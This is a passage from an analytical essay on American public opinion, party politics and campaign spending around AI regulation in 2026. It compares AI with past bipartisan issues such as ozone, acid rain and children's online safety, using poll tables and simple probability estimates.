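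The gap between the parties also depends on the harm. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs. Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. The gap was 30 points on economic inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI.

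### Support for regulation

Republicans and Democrats both lean toward regulation, Democrats more strongly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation in early 2026, as ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports. In an online poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), voters chose between safety and innovation. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, most registered voters wanted the government to write new rules, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives that poll's results by party.

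| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Want stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, registered voters | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
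| Want more regulation | Navigator Research, October 1–5, 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

ScienceBlog's article says the party gap on AI regulation shrinks to almost nothing, but its own figures put the gap at 24 points. The article contrasts this with gaps of 65 to 76 points on other issues, but those come from a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Donald Trump. On that question, the gap for AI was 65 points, which was the smallest of any issue in the survey but still very large.

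Annenberg's wording may also have put off some Republicans, because saying that the government has done too little criticizes a government their party runs. Saying that they want more regulation is less critical. The surveys were also more than six months apart, so events in between could explain part of the difference.

None of these questions mentions a specific remedy, and people who want more regulation may disagree about who should write the rules. In Pew's 2025 results, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. More than half of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans. When Navigator let people pick up to three regulators they trusted, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency.

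### Trust in AI companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

Axios reports that Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These are points on a reputation scale, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage gaps in other polls, and a company's reputation covers more than safety.

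Anthropic ranked 15th overall, with a gap of only 1 point, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people were judging only AI technology, the two companies should have had similar gaps. The contrast suggests some people judge a company partly by how it gets along with the president, though two companies are a small sample.

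Most Americans know little about the executives most closely associated with frontier AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 65 percent were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83 percent with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Elon Musk is much better known. Favorable views of him exceeded unfavorable ones by 31 percentage points among Republicans but trailed them by 20 points among all Americans.

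### Slowing down and falling behind China

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Asked about the speed of AI's development, 64 percent said "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow." *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast."

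In the same week, Quinnipiac asked whether American companies should slow down, which is a different question from whether AI is moving too fast. Thirty percent of adults said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent said companies should slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

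Support weakened when a poll mentioned foreign rivals. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, too, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries such as China highly important.

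Quinnipiac told respondents that slowing down would make AI safer, while Politico told them about the possible downside. Both wordings are fair, but a politician arguing against a slowdown would use Politico's. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent of adults thought it important to stay ahead of China, but it did not ask them to rank that against safety. Polls that ask about a slowdown without mentioning China therefore probably overstate how many Republicans would support a real proposal.

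### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Five polls in September and early October 2026 gave different answers to this question. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats, though Rasmussen gives the party figures only to subscribers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also showed Democrats well ahead.

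| Poll | Date and sample | Trust Democrats | Trust Republicans | Neither, both or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Published September 15, voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Rasmussen Reports | September 16–17 and 20, 1,074 likely voters | Ahead | Behind | Not public |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | About 2 in 10 | About 2 in 10 | About 6 in 10 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 29, registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |
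| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Much of the conflict between the polls comes from how easily people could avoid choosing a party. AP-NORC counted people who trusted neither party or both equally. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Suppose that of 100 voters, 20 firmly trust Republicans on AI, 20 firmly trust Democrats, and 60 have no preference. If a pollster presses those 60 to choose and they split 33–27, one party leads 53–47. If the pollster lets them decline, the parties tie 20–20.

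This doesn't fully explain why Quinnipiac and the Times disagreed. Democrats had nearly the same share in both polls, but the Republican share was 13 points lower in Quinnipiac's. Some people who leaned Republican may have preferred not to choose. Opinion may also have changed during those two weeks, since Trump dismissed the warnings about AI just before the Times published its poll. The Republican lead in the Times poll was also within the margin of error. Democrats led on every other issue in that poll, including immigration and the economy, so the lead did not come from an unusually Republican sample.

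Even committed partisans were unsure which party would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it, and roughly 3 in 10 of each said neither party was. In Navigator's poll, 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or didn't know, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. Democrats had a modest advantage on AI by October, but not the kind they have long had on the environment.

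According to Navigator, the share of voters who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. By comparison, 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

### Jobs and economic beliefs

Voters' beliefs about who will gain or lose from AI could divide the parties. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of these beliefs by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found four sets of beliefs.

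People at one end expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and tended to favor policies that help people adapt, such as retraining. People at the other end expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers, and preferred to delay or prevent job losses, for instance by regulating businesses or banning some systems. These beliefs were already associated with political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could use them to win votes. But a single survey can't show whether economic beliefs lead people to a party or the party shapes their beliefs.

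The parties' supporters also use AI at work at different rates, but mostly because they have different jobs. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) analyzed a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. After accounting for education, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. When the analysis also compared people in the same occupations and industries, the difference reversed.

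Differences in the jobs Republicans and Democrats hold did not explain their fear of losing those jobs. Bloom and Makridis found no detectable party gap in how people rated that risk through 2025, but a 4.2-point gap by early 2026. In the Annenberg survey from about the same time, 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The gap may be larger in this survey because its question also covers lost hours.

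### Trump's statements and Republican opinion

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax." Two weeks later he met technology executives at the White House and announced that the industry would police itself. The companies agreed to outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, but the agreement listed no consequences for breaking it. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

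Trump had therefore stopped dismissing the danger but still opposed strong measures against it. Republican voters could take the November remarks as permission to worry about AI, but not as support for a law binding its developers.

Many Republicans seemed unsure where Trump stood in September. *Trump and AI* surveyed voters on the two days after the "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. Another 18 percent disapproved of it, and 42 percent were unsure. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42 percent said innovation, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent were unsure. Other Republicans were also taking different positions. Steve Bannon wanted federal action, and candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI.

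Navigator's surveys are the best evidence on whether Republican voters changed their views of AI. In December 2025, 55 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 38 percent unfavorably, a net rating of +17. That rating fell to −1 in September 2026, when warnings from AI companies' leaders were in the news, and rose to +15 in early October, after the White House meeting. The recovery is consistent with Republicans following Trump, but AI's rating also rose by 10 points among all Americans, so alarm over the warnings may simply have faded.

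Chance could also account for much of the rebound. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error on the change in their net rating would be

1.96 × √((0.95 + 0.91) / 400) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points, where 0.95 and 0.91 are the variances of one person's answer in September and October, counting a favorable view as +1 and an unfavorable one as −1. Weighting the samples would raise the margin further, perhaps to about the size of the 16-point change itself.

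People can also like AI more and still want rules for it. In October, after the "hoax" remark and the White House meeting, 61 percent of Republicans favored more regulation in both the Navigator and the Reuters/Ipsos polls. A third of them told Reuters/Ipsos that Trump's administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. All of these polls came before Trump's November statements, so they can't show how Republicans responded.

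An experiment like Guisinger and Saunders's could separate Trump's influence from that of other news by telling some people that he supports an audit rule for AI developers and others that he opposes it. If Republicans in both groups gave similar answers, their support for regulation would probably survive his opposition. Commenting on the Annenberg results, Levendusky, who ran the 2007 experiment on party cues, said the public was still waiting to see what politicians would do.

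## Which conditions kept these issues bipartisan, and does AI meet them?

Of the seven conditions, support from a leader of the more reluctant party best separates the issues that stayed bipartisan from those that did not. This is weak evidence that such leaders cause agreement, because they often endorse what their party already accepts. AI fully meets few of the conditions, and how many it meets depends on which risk and which rule are being considered.

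The table rates each case by one main measure because the answers depend on the measure. The last two rows list hazards that divided people politically.

| Measure | Cheap remedy | Firms accept it | Sympathetic victims | Acceptable type of remedy | No party owns issue | Low attention | Leader of reluctant party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1988 | Present | Present | Present | Mixed | Absent | Mixed | Present |
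| Acid rain law, 1990 | Mixed | Mixed | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Y2K repairs, 1998 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Mixed | Present |
| Genetic discrimination law, 2008 | Present | Mixed | Present | Mixed | Mixed | Present | Present |
| Opioid treatment laws, 2016–18 | Present | Present | Mixed | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Mixed | Mixed | Present | Mixed | Present | Absent | Mixed |
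| Nuclear licensing law, 2024 | Mixed | Present | Absent | Present | Mixed | Present | Present |
| Cyber information-sharing law, 2015 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Mixed | Mixed | Present |
| Climate bill, 2009 | Absent | Absent | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Mixed | Absent |
| HPV vaccine mandates, 2007 | Present | Present | Mixed | Mixed | Present | Absent | Mixed |

These ratings are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably change several. Insurers had accepted the genetic discrimination bill by 2008, for example, but employers' groups had fought it for years. Nuclear power fits the table badly, because both parties voted to loosen the rules on a hazard and nobody campaigned for its victims. Texas governor Rick Perry, a Republican, ordered an HPV vaccine mandate in 2007, but his own legislature overturned it.

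### Which conditions separate the two groups

Seven of the eight bipartisan measures had a clear supporter among the leaders of the party more likely to object. The exception, the Kids Online Safety Act, had support from Senator Marsha Blackburn but not from Speaker Mike Johnson, and it is the only one of the eight that never took effect.

The cost of the remedy and opposition from firms help explain why the parties split over climate change. But they also split over HPV vaccine mandates, even though the vaccine was cheap for the harm it prevented and its manufacturer wanted the mandates. A cheap remedy and industry support are therefore not enough to prevent a split. Having an acceptable type of remedy fits the cases slightly better, since every bipartisan issue met that condition at least partly and climate change and the HPV vaccine did not fully meet it.

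Which party voters trusted more on an issue, and how closely the public followed it, explain little about whether it stayed bipartisan. Voters trusted Democrats more on the environment when Congress acted on ozone and acid rain, while neither party had that advantage on HPV vaccination. The public paid close attention to both opioids and the HPV vaccine.

Several of these conditions may be results of bipartisan agreement as well as causes of it. Reagan approved deep CFC cuts only after the Senate had urged them, and DuPont accepted limits partly because it expected them anyway. Reporters tend to ignore bills that nobody fights over. Republicans turned against emissions trading as climate policy divided the parties, so a party's dislike of a remedy can be a result of the split.

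Comparisons within a case are better evidence. Hackers threatened much the same systems in 2012 and 2015, but most Republican senators supported the bill only in 2015, when it contained no security standards. By then, Republicans had also won control of the Senate and stood to get more of the credit. On opioids, the two parties in the House nearly agreed on treatment, then split over prison terms about a week later. Both comparisons suggest that the remedy, and who has to bear it, matters more than the table alone indicates.

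### How little eight cases can prove

Seven conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table covers at most ten of them. Even its clearest pattern could be luck. Suppose supportive leaders make no difference, and seven of them happen to fall at random among the ten cases. The chance that both divided cases land among the three without one is

(3/10) × (2/9) = 1/15

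or about 7 percent. But there are seven conditions to look through. If they were independent, and each had the same 1-in-15 chance of looking this good by luck, the chance that at least one would is

1 − (14/15)^7 ≈ 0.38

The cases are not independent either. Supporters of the Kyoto climate treaty used the ozone treaty as their model, and opponents of KOSA knew what had happened after earlier internet laws. Anyone who rates the cases also knows how they ended.

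A few cases can disprove a strong claim. Ozone shows that an issue can stay bipartisan for years even if its subject is associated with one party, and the HPV vaccine shows that a company's support does not guarantee agreement between the parties. Applying the conditions to AI can therefore show where trouble is likely, but it can't give a probability.

### Does AI have a substitute for CFCs?

DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to sell another chemical that did the same job. AI developers have no such substitute, because the general ability that makes a frontier model dangerous is also what customers pay for. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can do so for the bank or for a thief. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests and monitor how people use it, but these safeguards add to the cost of the same product, as a scrubber does at a power plant, rather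 than replacing it with a safer one.

Testing and paperwork probably add little cost. In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Both estimates concern uses such as screening job applicants, so they are a poor guide to the costs for frontier AI. However, the largest developers already do a good deal of testing.

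Slowing development would cost much more. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). If a new model would add $20 billion a year to a company's sales, a 90-day delay would lose or postpone about $5 billion of them. The company would lose less if its competitors also had to wait, because its customers couldn't switch to a better model. DuPont preferred a treaty to purely American rules for a similar reason.

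The benefits are even harder to estimate. The Reagan administration's economists could start from an official forecast of skin cancer deaths, but Congress has no accepted forecast of harm from AI. Suppose a rule costs $20 billion a year and would help prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A senator who thinks it lowers the chance by 1 point would estimate the benefits at five times the cost, while one who thinks it lowers the chance by 0.01 points would estimate them at one-twentieth of the cost. Both could defend their votes on economic grounds, so a cost-benefit analysis is unlikely to settle this dispute the way it helped settle the one in Reagan's cabinet.

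### What AI companies want

DuPont dominated American CFC production, so its change of mind largely decided the industry's position. AI companies compete closely and disagree about regulation.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed on November 30, 2026 that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost."

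They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-tenth scores 10, and one that gives each a probability of one-half scores 2. A lower score means better prediction. A limit based on a single number would be easier to write, but two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do with tools. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

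On the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and govern the pace of frontier development. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that the ideas had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic." Anthropic risks repeating Merck's experience with the HPV vaccine.

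### Campaign money in both parties

The companies' leaders and investors also paid for rival political networks in the 2026 elections. One of these networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors include Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman's two positions are compatible, since developers could agree on limits without a law, but they make it hard to tell whether OpenAI would support binding rules.

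Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers gave to Public First's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by all AI-focused super PACs through November 6, with $27.9 million from groups that favor light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favor stronger rules. Stan reports a total of $79 million, using a different tracker. The often-quoted figure of $250 million includes cryptocurrency groups (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

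The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then grew cautious, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

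By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Public First had more success, but mostly with Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law. Four of the Republicans it backed lost, while Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so these results are weak evidence of what voters thought of each candidate's AI policy. The results still affect the next Congress, because Public First wanted champions in both parties and got them mainly in one.

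Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make AI industry funding a liability for the candidates it helped. All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost. Nine were Republicans, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had sponsored a chatbot safety bill with a Democrat. Republicans have less reason to cooperate on a bill if they expect such groups to oppose them anyway.

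### Would restraint pay if China kept going?

The EPA estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country joined the treaty. Whether the United States would gain from restraining AI without other countries depends on the risk. Rules that stop American chatbots from harming American children, or an American company's AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers, are worth having whatever China does.

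Loss of human control is a harder case, because a catastrophe that began in China could reach the United States. Supporters of restraint can answer that American developers create much of the danger. If American developers cause a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and Chinese developers cause a 1 percent chance, the combined risk is about 3 percent. American rules that halved the American risk would lower the total to about 2 percent, even if China did nothing. Opponents can reply that the rules might let less careful Chinese developers take the lead. If that raised the Chinese risk to 3 percent, the total would rise to about 4 percent, even with the American risk halved.

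The United States could also lose military and economic advantages. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives national competition as one reason to keep building more capable systems. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down somewhat, coordinating with China on safety and continuing to restrict its access to chips, so that American companies have time to be careful. But that policy depends on export controls, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has taken the opposing position on China all year, as Parekh notes.

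The US and China have begun to cooperate on AI but have not agreed to limit it. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xi Jinping said during the same visit that AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports. The agreement resembles the Vienna convention of 1985, which set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which did limit them, followed two years later, but by then American producers expected to gain from controls.

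Rivalry with China could just as easily unite the parties against restraint. In 1997, the prospect of one-sided climate limits united the Senate in opposition, and Democrats and Republicans might likewise reject an AI rule that appeared to leave China free to go ahead.

### Ownership, attention and leaders

Neither party had a firm advantage with voters on AI by October 2026, but Democrats now have more reason to seek one. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) are more cautious, noting that larger shares of voters named corruption, the cost of living and other issues.

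AI now draws enough attention that committees are unlikely to settle its rules quietly. High attention also pushed both parties to act on opioids, but they responded mostly with grants. A bill that restrains some of the country's most valuable companies faces stronger opposition than grants do.

AI also lacks the supportive leader that most of the bipartisan cases had. President Trump's voluntary accord with six AI companies covers audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord makes it easier for a Republican to call audits reasonable, but Trump still opposes strong regulation. Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Jay Obernolte support binding rules, though neither can set the Republican Party's position.

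### Which AI risk resembles which case?

People speak of "AI risk" as one subject, but its parts have different victims and remedies.

| Risk from AI | Closest case | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Children's online safety | Both parties sympathize with the families but disagree about age checks and speech | A chatbot's words come from the company's own product |
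| Cyberattack | Cybersecurity | Companies accept sharing warnings more readily than mandates | The developer of a model can put everyone else's systems at risk |
| Job loss | Aid for coal miners in the acid rain debate | The parties disagree about what government owes workers | AI could affect workers in nearly every state |
| Loss of human control | Ozone before 1985, or climate change | Experts warn of a global harm that most people cannot see | Developers have no substitute, and nobody has measured the damage |

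Protecting children is the issue most likely to keep support from both parties, but the two chambers can still block each other, as happened with KOSA. On cyberattacks, Congress will probably find it easier to fund defenses and share warnings than to require developers to prove a model is safe before release.

Job loss looks more likely to divide the parties. In 1990 they split far more over aid for miners than over the clean air bill itself. Republicans and Democrats could likewise agree that AI is eliminating jobs and still disagree about taxes, benefits and whether to slow the technology down.

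Concern about loss of control of AI could stay bipartisan or become partisan. Ozone depletion was also a forecast at first, and the public had largely lost interest before scientists measured the ozone hole. A serious AI accident might persuade doubters in the same way. But some senators would see it as evidence that companies cannot control their models, while others would see a security failure that the company has since fixed.

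A bill that combines these risks could become as divisive as the most divisive one. Sponsors who add a tax to help displaced workers to a testing rule, or preemption of state laws to a child-safety bill, may gain supporters in one party and lose them in the other.

### Why AI may divide the parties, and why it may not

The history of climate change is the best reason to expect the parties to split over AI. Climate change divided voters only after Democrats championed action and the remedies became expensive, and AI has begun to follow a similar pattern. By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans were, and opposing the industry had helped them in the midterms. A binding rule would regulate private business, which many Republicans dislike, and the president has given his voters a reason to oppose one by arguing that the US must move quickly to compete with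 China. Democrats may also prefer to keep the issue for the 2028 election instead of sharing credit for a modest law.

The best argument against a partisan split is that AI doesn't threaten one party's voters the way climate policy threatened coal and oil regions. Much of the industry is in California, and many Republican voters distrust it. Gage reports that communities in ten states voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, nearly 20 of them in Ohio, which Trump won three times. Republican voters still favored more regulation after Trump called the fear of extinction a "hoax." Because AI companies disagree with one another, Republicans who support safety rules can find business allies more easily than Republicans who supported climate policy could. Trump also leaves office in January 2029, so AI could meet the missing condition, the one that best separated the issues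 that stayed bipartisan from those that didn't, under the next Republican nominee.

However, people who oppose a data center do not necessarily support auditing AI models, and Republicans who want regulation in general have not yet faced a fight over a particular law. A partisan split therefore seems more likely over rules that would slow frontier developers than over protecting children, sharing warnings about attacks or requiring companies to report accidents.
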